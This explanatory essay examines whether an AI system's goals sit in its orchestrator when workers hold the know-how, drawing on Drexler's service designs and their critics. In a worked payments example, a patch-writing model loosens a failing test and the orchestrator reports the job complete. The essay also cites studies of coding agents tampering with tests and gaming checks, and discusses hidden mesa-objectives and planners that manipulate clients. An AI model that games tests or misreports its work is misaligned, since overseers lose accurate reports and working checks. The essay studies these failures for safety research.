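# Where an AI system's goals lie when know-how is separated from decision-making

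## The division of labour and the claim about goals

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending requests to a website, and using the result of each action to choose the next. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Engineers often split the work within an agent, so that one component decides what to do and others hold the know-how for doing it. Some proposals for AI safety are based on the hope that only the deciding component has goals. If so, people who want to check or change what the whole system pursues need to inspect only that component, and can treat the rest as equipment.

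### How engineers put an agent together

A language model on its own only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. This code is also called the runtime. Tools are programs that the harness runs at the model's request, such as a command line, a web search or a database.

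The parts work together in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The runtime first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do on the machine, and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the runtime executes it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt approaches the maximum length the model can process, the runtime replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

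Much of what looks like the model's behaviour therefore depends on the code around it. In the typical design described in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), the runtime determines which tools exist, what counts as success, when to stop, how to recover from errors and what memory persists. It also holds the standing text that specifies the agent's goals, role and constraints. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that updating the runtime can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour without any change to the model. However, as developers train models on the outcomes of long sequences of tool calls, rules for choosing tools and for stopping can move from the runtime's code into the model.

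Larger systems add a second division. An orchestrator decides which tasks to do, in what order, and which component will do each one, and workers carry them out. A worker may be plain code, a trained model, or a model that itself calls tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that analyses the user's question, saves a plan to memory and creates subagents that search in parallel. When they return their findings, the lead agent decides whether to assign more work. *PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-part version for web browsing. Asked to follow the top contributor of a software project, the planner writes steps such as "navigate to the Contributors section", and the executor turns each step into clicks.

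The division goes much deeper in some systems than in others. Erdogan and colleagues trained the planner and the executor separately, each on data for its own role. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. All thousand agents ran the same model, and only their prompts distinguished the lead from the helpers. Engineers also undo the division when it stops helping. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several business deployments a single agent with written instructions frequently outperformed a design with subagents, although the company still recommends subagents for parallel work and for tasks that would overload one prompt.

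### Where know-how sits

Know-how, or procedural knowledge, is the ability to carry out a kind of task. Decision-making here means choosing which tasks to carry out and to what end. Know-how can be stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as when a model learns to write Python. Such a skill is hard to inspect because it is spread across billions of parameters, as Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) note in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. Know-how can also be stored in code. A sorting program, for example, sorts a list more reliably and with less computation than a language model does.

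Know-how can also be stored in written instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes folders called skills, each with a file of guidance for a type of task. The runtime at first shows the model only each skill's name and description, and the model opens the full text when it seems relevant to the task. A skill for PDF documents supplies know-how as both prose and code. It has a separate page on filling in forms and a Python script that extracts the form fields. The model can run the script without reading it.

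*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and runtime on 87 tasks, with and without skill folders curated by human experts. With the folders, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with no change to any model's weights, and every combination improved. On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agents write their own skills first. Those agents scored 8 to 12 percentage points lower than agents with no skills, which suggests that the curated folders contained know-how that the models could not readily produce themselves.

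Instructions of this kind usually cover more than technique. Zhou and colleagues divide the content of a skill into procedures, rules of thumb for choosing between options, and "normative constraints", which set out when a way of doing the task is acceptable. A single skill file for payment software might explain how to run the tests and also forbid changing them, so it tells the agent what to respect as well as how to do the task.

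### A failing payments test

Suppose a shop's software includes a test that compares the total on a customer's receipt with the amount charged to the customer's card. A programmer changes how the receipt rounds sales tax, so the two figures differ by a cent and the test fails. The shop's engineer tells an orchestrator to fix the test without changing what the shop charges customers. The orchestrator has a code searcher that finds the relevant files, a patch writer that changes them, and a test runner that executes the test and returns a pass or a fail. The searcher and the runner can be plain programs, but the patch writer is a language model with its own tools.

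The engineer wants the receipt's rounding corrected. Suppose the patch writer instead loosens the comparison in the test file so that a one-cent difference counts as a match. The test runner returns a pass. The orchestrator receives the patch and the pass, and tells the engineer that the work is complete. Customers still pay the right amount, but their receipts are still wrong, and the shop has lost the check that would have caught a real one-cent overcharge later. An engineer who read the orchestrator's instructions and plan would find no intention to weaken the test.

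Real coding agents do this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists it as a way to cheat on programming tasks under the name "test-oracle tampering", which means changing the tests, expected outputs or other material that determines whether code counts as correct. But of the three proprietary coding agents in *EvilGenie* (2025), only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file. Protecting that file would not prevent all cheating. The coding agents in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) had instructions to leave the tests alone, and some of the tests required two different outputs for the same input. An agent could still cheat by writing a function that counts its own calls and changes its answer accordingly.

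The rate of cheating depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat, by any method, across 25 ordinary tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports tracker results ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An orchestrator could send the same instruction to two patch writers built on different models and get an honest repair from one and a doctored test from the other.

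### Given goals, subgoals and own goals

Whether a patch writer that doctors tests has a goal of its own depends on what "goal" means. A given goal is an aim that a component receives as input and drops when the input changes. "Correct the receipt without changing the charge" is a given goal for the patch writer. A subgoal is an aim that the patch writer adopts as a means to the given goal and drops when the task is over. Here, it may be to find the line of code that rounds the tax. An own goal is an aim that shapes a component's outputs whatever aim it is given. If training had left the patch writer with a tendency to pursue passing tests for its own sake, passing tests would be an own goal.

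Changing the task helps to separate these cases. The engineer could ask for a new test that fails for as long as the rounding error remains. A patch writer that works only from given goals will write a failing test. A patch writer with its own goal of passing tests will tend to write one that passes, and to do the same on other tasks where passing is the wrong result. One doctored test settles very little, because the orchestrator may have shortened the job to "make this test pass", in which case the patch writer pursued a badly worded given goal, or the patch writer may have misjudged which of the two files contained the mistake.

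Planning does not show that a component has goals of its own either. To plan is to choose present outputs for the sake of a later result. A patch writer plans when it adds a line to record the two totals so that the next run will reveal which is wrong, but the end it plans toward came from outside. A car's navigation system likewise compares thousands of routes without having a preferred destination. Anthropic's research subagents also plan their searches, looking for gaps after each result and refining the next query, so they clearly do more than execute fixed commands. But watching them plan cannot show whether any aim of theirs would survive a change of instructions. Planning still matters because a component that had its own goal could pursue it much more effectively by planning.

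### The localization claim

The localization claim holds that, in a system divided this way, people can read and change the system's goals at the orchestrator alone. Part of its appeal comes from designs such as Eric Drexler's AI services, which provide general competence through a collection of bounded services instead of one autonomous agent. The claim needs five premises, which are reconstructed here from what it requires and not quoted from any advocate.

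1. Components that do not choose ends can supply know-how.
2. Training a component for skill gives it no ends of its own.
3. Workers make no consequential choices beyond those passed down to them.
4. People can read and change the orchestrator's goals.
5. The system pursues what its orchestrator pursues.

The first premise is plainly true of some components, such as the test runner, which supplies a skill and makes no decisions. It is less clearly true of skill files, because their normative constraints can specify what an agent should respect as well as how it should proceed.

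The second premise applies when the worker is trained. Developers often have to train for the skill they want. When Erdogan and colleagues used off-the-shelf models as planner and executor, they completed only 14% of the tasks on a web-browsing benchmark. A system whose training included synthetic examples of plans and actions completed 58%. Such training selects for results. It could in principle produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches among options and ranks them by some objective. That objective may differ from the one its developers intended.

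A worker with no goals of its own can still violate the third premise, because instructions don't cover every choice it has to make. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave its subagents short tasks such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. More detailed instructions reduced the problem, but a planner cannot specify what it doesn't yet know. Erdogan and colleagues' planner could not name a project's top contributor until the executor had opened the right page, so they had it revise the plan after every step. Frequent revision returns some choices to the planner, but the executor still makes those that come up between revisions.

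The orchestrator's plans are usually in plain language, which seems to support the fourth premise. However, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible account made up afterwards, unconnected with the computation that produced its output. As for the fifth premise, the orchestrator is not the only source of direction, even when every worker obeys it. In the Fermat experiment, some of the team's persistence came from the runtime, which sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

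### Methods for looking inside a network

We cannot determine what a trained component pursues from its written output alone. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, work with activations, which are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer revises that vector. Activations differ with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. If the patch writer detects that a file is a test, its activations contain some trace of that fact.

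A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no question, it commonly computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector of activations, w and b are fitted to labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. Researchers could record the patch writer's activations just before each edit and train a probe to predict whether the edit will alter a test. Accurate predictions on new cases would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, since activations also carry information that doesn't affect what the network does next.

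Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular activations to produce its output. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, for example a task with and without a sentence forbidding changes to the tests. They then repeat one run with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. If the patch writer now repairs the code, after altering the test in the original run, the replacement activations affect that choice. If nothing changes, the network may not rely on those activations, or it may reach the same result through others.

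Steering pushes a model's behaviour one way by adding a fixed direction v to its activations h, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations on two contrasting sets of examples and subtracting one average from the other. A direction that kept the patch writer away from test files would be useful in practice because it would work without retraining. But it would be weaker evidence about the patch writer's goals, because a strong enough push can change behaviour through internal processes that had no part in the original choice.

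## Designs that separate know-how from decisions, and the dispute over them

The first premise of the localization claim is that components can supply know-how without choosing ends. A test runner plainly does this. It is much harder for a system that must do everything a capable agent can do, including planning, while people choose the ends. Critics doubt that such a system can be built, or that it could compete with systems that do not divide the work. An argument for one of these doubts often has no bearing on the other.

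### Services instead of an agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services and argued against a picture of advanced AI then common among safety researchers, in which a single agent improves itself, understands the world better than people do, and acts to bring about whatever it values. A service is a task that a system performs on request, such as translating a page or designing a bridge. Services become comprehensive once they include developing new services, because some combination of existing and newly built systems can then do whatever people want done. The collection would be generally intelligent without any single system in it needing general aims.

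His main example is translation. A translator improves with knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, so the best one might know more than any human. Its task still begins with one text and ends with another. If developers optimise it for quality and low cost, any computation it uses for other purposes makes it do worse by those measures. Vast knowledge therefore need not lead to strategic behaviour. The example supports the first premise well for tasks with a clear end, but it leaves open what happens when the product is a plan for changing the world.

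Drexler models planning on engineering design. One component talks with the client and writes an informal description of the request, which another turns into technical specifications. A loop then generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against the client's objectives and limits. Other systems screen the finished designs before anyone builds one. The system as a whole plans, since it selects means to an end, but no component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world. A component can still acquire such an aim if training produces a mesa-optimizer inside it.

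A planner could also pursue results by manipulating the people it advises. Drexler's remedy is to reward the planner only for the value a plan would have if the client accepted it. Suppose that a plan x would be worth v(x) if carried out, that the client accepts it with probability p(x), and that a rejected plan is worth nothing. If developers reward results, the planner learns to maximise p(x)·v(x). A plan worth 8 with a 90% chance of acceptance then scores 7.2, while a plan worth 10 with a 50% chance scores only 5. The planner could raise its score further by hiding a plan's drawbacks. If developers reward only v(x), persuasion does not raise its score. Training therefore need not reward influence over the client's decision, but Drexler admits that market pressure still may, because the most popular adviser may be the one that tells clients what they like to hear.

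He expects much of the safety to come from the structure. Developers can test each component on its own, limit what it knows and remembers, and set rival systems to find faults in one another's proposals. The rival systems must be diverse, since near-identical ones could not check each other independently. He does not think the structure is sufficient. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks that people could use the services to build dangerous agents and that interacting services might start to behave like an agent nobody intended.

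### Who proposes, who judges and who acts

In 2019 Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole of human knowledge. But soon a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Language models also weakened his argument that combining many abilities in one system would add needless complexity, because general agents turned out to be easier to build than he had assumed.

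Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) nevertheless cites these models as support for his side, arguing that high-level intelligence does not require goals because they acquired their abilities by predicting text, without pursuing anything in the world. It concedes that they readily play agents, including the deceptive and power-seeking machines in the stories they trained on. It also notes that training on people's ratings of a model's outputs could give the model strong preferences. That exception matters more now than in 2023, because developers also train models on the outcomes of long sequences of tool calls. The absence of goals in a pure text predictor is weak evidence that a model lacks them after such training.

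Drexler's open agency model assigns planning, judging and acting to different roles. People supply a goal as a prompt. Several generative models, which produce varied outputs on request, propose plans, and most of these go unused. Other models criticise and compare the proposals. Agents with budgets and schedules carry out the selected plan a step at a time, and independent monitors report on the results so that the plan can change. In *Role Architectures*, people choose between the plans, and the models only help them understand the options.

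To fix the failing payments test, the engineer would ask for a correct receipt and an unchanged charge. Three models might each propose a repair. One critic would compare charges before and after each repair, another would look for edits to the test file, and the engineer would pick a repair. The patch writer would apply it to a small share of receipts, and a monitor would compare those receipts with the card charges before the repair was applied to more receipts.

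Drexler expects each part of this arrangement to ease a familiar worry about single agents. A model that receives its goal in a prompt has no standing goal to defend when people change the prompt. Plans must be intelligible to the components that carry them out, so people can often read them too, and can reject any that are poorly explained. Limits on time and money leave less room for a secret bid for power. Because people direct the system continuously, they do not have to get its goal right on the first try. However, setting the goal by prompt offers this protection only if the proposer has no goal of its own. A proposer with its own goal could write plans that served it under any prompt, and safety would then depend on the critics and monitors.

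*Role Architectures* argues that separate roles are worth having even if one capable model could fill all of them. A new role may then require only a new prompt, and additional checks require computing time instead of salaries. Sharing one model saves money, but it is in tension with the earlier demand for diversity, because ten roles created by prompting the same model may all have the same blind spots. If training has left that model with a goal of its own, the proposer, the critic and the monitor may all share it.

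Other safeguards in *Role Architectures* limit how long a model works and how much depends on it. Each model performs one bounded task and then starts afresh, so it cannot easily carry a project of its own from one task to the next. A model can still produce a long-term plan in a short task. Persistent memory weakens this protection, so the article recommends memory that people can read and trace to its sources. It also recommends keeping the stakes of any single proposal or action low, so that people can use models that usually do roughly what they want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

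### Planning as a function

These designs assume that a component can plan for a result without having that result as its own goal. Agency can be divided into four parts. Goals are the results an agent is trying to achieve. Situational awareness is its knowledge of the circumstances relevant to those goals. Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that would serve a goal in those circumstances, and implementation capacity is the ability to carry out those actions.

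People combine goals, knowledge, planning and action, but they also rely on one another for them. A patient wants to get well and can take medicine, while a doctor supplies the diagnosis and the treatment plan. A company's goal is to make money for its shareholders, and its board, which has a legal duty to that goal, works out how. The executor of a will supplies the knowledge, planning and action needed to carry out a dead person's wishes. These planners also have personal goals, which professional standards require them to set aside.

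Planning capacity by itself is a function, f(s, g) = a. It takes a description s of the situation and a goal g, and returns an action a that would serve g reasonably well in s. Because the goal is an input, the function does not need to contain one. Even people, who have goals of their own, can plan for goals they do not share. For example, a homeowner choosing locks can work out how a burglar would get in.

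In these terms, one can look for a goal of the planner's own by keeping s fixed and changing g. If a planner's plans for repairing software, booking travel and hiring staff all route money to the same account, then f contains an aim that did not come from g. A planner that never proposes breaking the law also behaves consistently across goals, but this is less worrying because it only rules out certain plans and does not push the rest toward a result.

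So planning without a goal of one's own is coherent, and simple planners already do it, but developers may not be able to train a strong, general planner of this kind. Some goal-directedness may develop along with the ability, and a dishonest developer could deliberately add a hidden aim. The four parts also depend on one another. Deciding what to find out next is planning that improves situational awareness, and what is worth finding out depends on the goal. A component that has to gather its own information therefore needs to know more about the purpose of the work than one that only follows a recipe.

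### Control inside and outside the model

Current agents separate these parts only partly. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes the degree of separation in terms of where control lies. Control means the mechanisms that connect a model's predictions to actions and correct them over time, such as permissions, memory, stopping rules and recovery from errors. It is exogenous if it lies outside the model, in the runtime or in human institutions, and endogenous if the model has learned it. The "Cartesian cut" is the boundary between the model and the runtime, an allusion to Descartes's division between mind and body.

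Everything that crosses this boundary must be text or a structured tool call, so engineers can log, filter and block it. This restriction also creates a bottleneck. If the model writing a patch is unsure which of two files contains the mistake, the runtime can respond only if the model expresses that doubt and an engineer has provided a way to handle it. Brains don't have this bottleneck, because the circuits that predict and the circuits that control action constantly exchange signals. Agents also become sensitive to details of the runtime, such as prompt layout. A poor result may therefore reflect a badly designed runtime, and a small repair to it can then enable abilities that no safety test had revealed.

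*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes three design pathways. One is bounded services, which include Drexler's and keep control outside the model. The model forecasts, plans or checks, and people retain the authority to act. This avoids persistent systems that act by themselves, but the model's advice can still steer what people do. If they accept it almost every time, they no longer control the model in any useful sense.

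Most agents today are Cartesian, with a trained model inside a runtime that engineers write. These agents are quick to build and easy to extend with tools, but they have the bottleneck, the sensitivity to detail, and errors that accumulate over long tasks. Integrated agents learn more of the control themselves, including when to stop and what to remember, from the consequences of their actions. They should cope better with changing conditions, but outsiders have fewer places to inspect or interrupt them.

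An engineer cannot tell from a diagram of the components which pathway a system is on. When training moves rules from the runtime into the model, every tool and message format can stay the same. The diagram would show the same orchestrator connected to the same workers, though the orchestrator would now decide less. This is a particular problem for the localization claim, which assumes that people can tell from the diagram where to look.

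### A planner and an executor at work

Results from PLAN-AND-ACT, the web-browsing system from Erdogan and colleagues, give some idea of how much the division helps in practice. They built both components from the same model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. To train the planner, they used another model to infer plans from the actions recorded in successful browsing sessions. They then generated 15,000 more plans, a third of them for kinds of task the system had failed. The table gives the share of 165 test tasks that different combinations completed.

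| Planner | With an untrained executor | With a trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, one fixed plan | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, new plan after each step | 44.2% | 53.9% |

Good decisions clearly help, since an executor with no special training did better under a trained planner that kept revising its plan than a trained executor did alone. But the untrained planner made the trained executor do worse, which Erdogan and colleagues attribute to plans that did not fit the actual websites and confused the executor. The planner evidently needed know-how too, because planning what to do on a shopping site or a code repository requires knowing how such sites work, so separating the two components did not put all the know-how in one of them.

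The executor still made some of the decisions. With a fixed plan, it had to interpret search results and order histories that the planner had never seen, and it struggled. When the planner issued a new plan after each step, success rose by about 10 percentage points with the trained executor and 15 with the untrained one, though the extra planning slowed the system down. PLAN-AND-ACT is good evidence that one component can supply skill while another decides what to do, but much weaker evidence that the two roles can be sharply separated.

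The pair also beat the best earlier result on these tasks, 49.1%, which came from a single model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens rewarded behaviour. PLAN-AND-ACT reached 57.6% once both components had learned to reason in writing before answering. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of dividing the work, because the planner had learned from thousands of synthetic plans and the single model's training included nothing equivalent.

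### Tasks that do not split where people would split them

Browsing tasks fall naturally into steps that people can name. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) doubted that more complex tasks do. His example was the essay he was writing. He relied throughout on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from reading and conversation and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

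Ngo does not object to modularity itself. The lobes of a human brain do different kinds of work, though no one designed that division of labor, and a person can still have dangerous goals. Ngo expects the best artificial modules to be similar, with divisions that emerge during training and that people may be unable to understand. If so, a developer who insists on modules with comprehensible tasks would end up with a weaker system. Ngo also argues that many services would need the same mental faculties, so it would be more efficient to build a single system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly.

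Language models have largely confirmed his point about shared faculties. *Role Architectures* answers that a shared model is compatible with separate roles. In machine learning, simple systems with broad training have often beaten elaborate designs, but that lesson is about how to build and train a network, and does not imply that people should give the network a complex job in one step. Even a model that can do everything needs a different prompt for each task. Comprehensible divisions also make it easier for engineers to find faults and reuse parts.

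This reply deals with shared faculties better than it deals with Ngo's essay. Someone who asks a language model for an essay normally has it do both the understanding and the writing, and would probably get a worse essay by separating them. In Anthropic's experience, a single agent with written instructions often outperformed a team of subagents, which suggests that the problem extends to ordinary business tasks. People often can't tell whether a task divides well until they try dividing it.

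Ngo also asks what would combine the services. An overseer that assigns them to new tasks of every kind would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans for a long time, so developers could hardly keep it as narrow as a translator. If it were goal-oriented, it could use all the other services for its own ends. This is a bigger problem for Drexler than for the localization claim, because Drexler hoped to avoid any component with open-ended goals, while the localization claim is only that the goals lie in the orchestrator, where Ngo also expects them to be. Drexler could divide the overseer into bounded services too, but Ngo points out that the disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer would perform.

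### Whether one part contains the whole problem

In a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler, which he warns may misrepresent the real one, the safety researcher Nate Soares argues that either the separate services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and so cannot do the work that matters, or at least one of them has it and poses the full problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Soares expects that a system's abilities will at some point extend rapidly into new domains while its alignment fails to keep up, and putting the system in a compartment would not prevent that.

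The dilemma assumes that powerful intelligence has a core that developers cannot spread over several bounded components. Soares does not defend this assumption in the dialogue, and says he is describing his view without arguing for it in full. PLAN-AND-ACT shows that dividing the work among components can succeed for browsing, but browsing is too easy a task to show whether such a core exists.

Drexler's designs do not require weak components, and he writes that a model of any capability could fill any role in an open agency. But a very capable planner must have no goal of its own, or other components must catch it if it does. Drexler holds that if developers keep the systems diverse, several intelligent systems could deceive people together only under peculiar and fragile conditions. Soares's argument gives no reason to reject this, but it does show how much depends on the critics, which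 would have to notice faults in the work of a planner that may be more capable than they are.

Another reply is that one part of the system would contain the alignment problem, but people would not have to trust that part. Suppose that one stage assembles a formal model of the relevant science, mostly from what people already know, and the next stage searches for an engineering solution. The danger would lie in the engineering stage, because that is where superhuman ingenuity would be used. People would write a formal specification of an acceptable solution. A model checker, which is a program that determines whether a design meets a specification in every situation a formal model allows, would reject any proposal that fell short. In the payments example, the specification could require the receipt to match the charge for every possible purchase and the test file to stay unchanged. The checker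 would then block the doctored test, whatever had led the patch writer to propose it.

Safety then depends on the formal model and the specification. If a design has harmful effects that the model leaves out, the checker cannot detect them. A critic may also suspect that building an adequate model of the world requires the kind of understanding that makes a system dangerous. The aim is also limited, because a method for safely completing particular large projects would not produce a system that people could permanently entrust with their future.

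### What is possible and what stays competitive

Soares has a further objection that does not depend on his dilemma. He expects undivided systems to gain abilities so quickly that they cause a catastrophe before people with divided systems can prevent it. If he is right, safe services would arrive too late to help, but they could still be possible. Ngo's summary of his objections combines safety and competitiveness. He says that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that a combination of weaker services has more difficulty competing with a unified agent. Someone could accept his point about competition and still believe that a safe and fairly capable collection of services can exist.

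Drexler distinguishes tactical from strategic decisions when he discusses competition. He expects machines to take over tactical decisions in missile defence and financial trading, where a slow response means a loss. Strategic decisions leave more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could pick from a short list or approve in advance a strategy that permits very fast responses. He concludes that senior decision-makers have little to gain from giving up their authority and will mostly choose to keep it.

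Ngo is less confident. He imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategic advice of one AI system or on the way another carries it out. The firm then has no reason to keep the executive, and the remaining systems may merge into one with an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than the others. People could also lose control while keeping their positions, if they come to approve whatever the system recommends.

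Chess gives Ngo's prediction some support. For about a decade, a human and a computer playing together could do better than a computer alone, but eventually the human became mostly a liability. The comparison is limited because the goal of chess is fixed, while an executive helps decide what the firm's goals should be. Better advice does not make that contribution worthless, but it may well make the executive's involvement look slow and expensive to a rival firm that manages without it.

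*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will gradually move into models unless someone deliberately resists, because learned behaviour keeps replacing hand-written orchestration. This would improve performance but reduce what outsiders can oversee. But developers will have less reason to move control inside the model if agents with external control become reliable over long tasks and depend less on the details of their runtimes.

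The pressure also varies with the work. Drexler himself thinks single agents are efficient for driving and board games, where decisions follow one another quickly. He recommends open agencies for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which require many skills over a long period. People already divide such projects among planners, contractors and auditors, partly to hold each accountable, so a developer who kept those divisions might lose very little.

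## What it takes for a component to have a goal

Drexler and his critics disagree about which components of a divided system would have goals, but their arguments do not show how to find out. The definition of an own goal does not settle it either, because it leaves open what counts as an aim. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several accounts of what an aim is, which differ even on whether a thermostat has one. A patch writer that tampers with tests could therefore have a goal on some accounts but not others.

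### Goals that help with prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what an object will do. The physical stance is to predict from the object's material and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will work as its makers intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything this last strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. A chess program meets this standard. Its opponent can't follow the computation but can assume that it is trying to win, which often narrows the many legal moves to about half a dozen likely ones.

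The strategy seems to work for everything, even furniture, but it doesn't always add predictive power. Dennett imagines a lectern that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone could predict that without attributing a desire to it.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that a goal must unite cases that no single lower-level explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them and only them. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains every closing of the switch. By this standard, a patch writer that loosens the comparison whenever a test fails may only have a habit. If it also rewrote expected outputs in one project and made the code detect the test in another, an aim of passing tests would explain what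 these actions have in common.

### Goals that guide an internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Two components that behave identically can therefore differ in whether they are optimizers, since one may run a search while the other applies rules that training happened to favour.

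Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a mesa-objective, which a trained network uses in its search, from a behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the network does. Even a brick has a behavioural objective if "behave like a brick" counts as one, but only an optimizer has an objective that helps produce its behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers, so a car's route planner qualifies even though the driver chooses the destination. They also doubt whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherently pursuing an unsafe objective. For example, a component that writes software patches might tamper with tests in many situations without searching, if it has learned enough rules for getting them to pass.

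### Goals that respond to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a third account, which relies on experiments. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that connects what a system observes to what it does. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

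Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, so its expected utility equals its chance of getting the cheese:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
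- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q falls to 0.1, the two values swap and left becomes the better choice. The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 at first and −0.4 after the move. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose would also reverse the better choice. If the experimenter did both, right would be better again.

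To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter changes one of these probabilities, runs enough trials for the mouse to learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes too. Both probabilities affect the rule, but this doesn't yet show whether the mouse values its position or the cheese. So the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, perhaps by giving out cheese at random wherever the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The mouse's choice is a decision because its rule adapts when the consequences of the choice change, and stops adapting if the choice no longer has any effects. Getting the cheese is a utility because the rule still adapts to changes in how cheese is obtained, even when getting it leads to nothing else.

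Kenton and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies every decision and utility and which of them belong to the same agent. For example, every agent must respond optimally to each change, and different agents must not share a utility. When a human and a robot assistant share one, the procedure treats them as a single agent. It could also treat an orchestrator and a perfectly obedient worker as one agent for the same reason, and this result would not show that the goal was in the orchestrator alone.

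### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ], with the maximum taken over π* in Π_U

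Here π is the policy under study, and U is a utility function, which represents the suspected goal by giving each outcome a number. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Σ_D sums over all decisions, and E_π averages over the situations and choices that π produces.

The policies π* are models of how a system pursuing U might behave. For each achievable average utility, Π_U contains the most random policy that achieves it, so the models range from poor to perfect at pursuing U. The first logarithm measures how well a model predicts the actual choice, and the second measures how well a blind guess predicts it. The maximum selects the model that predicts best.

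Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess between two options gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how predictable the mouse is, regardless of whether it seeks or avoids the cheese.

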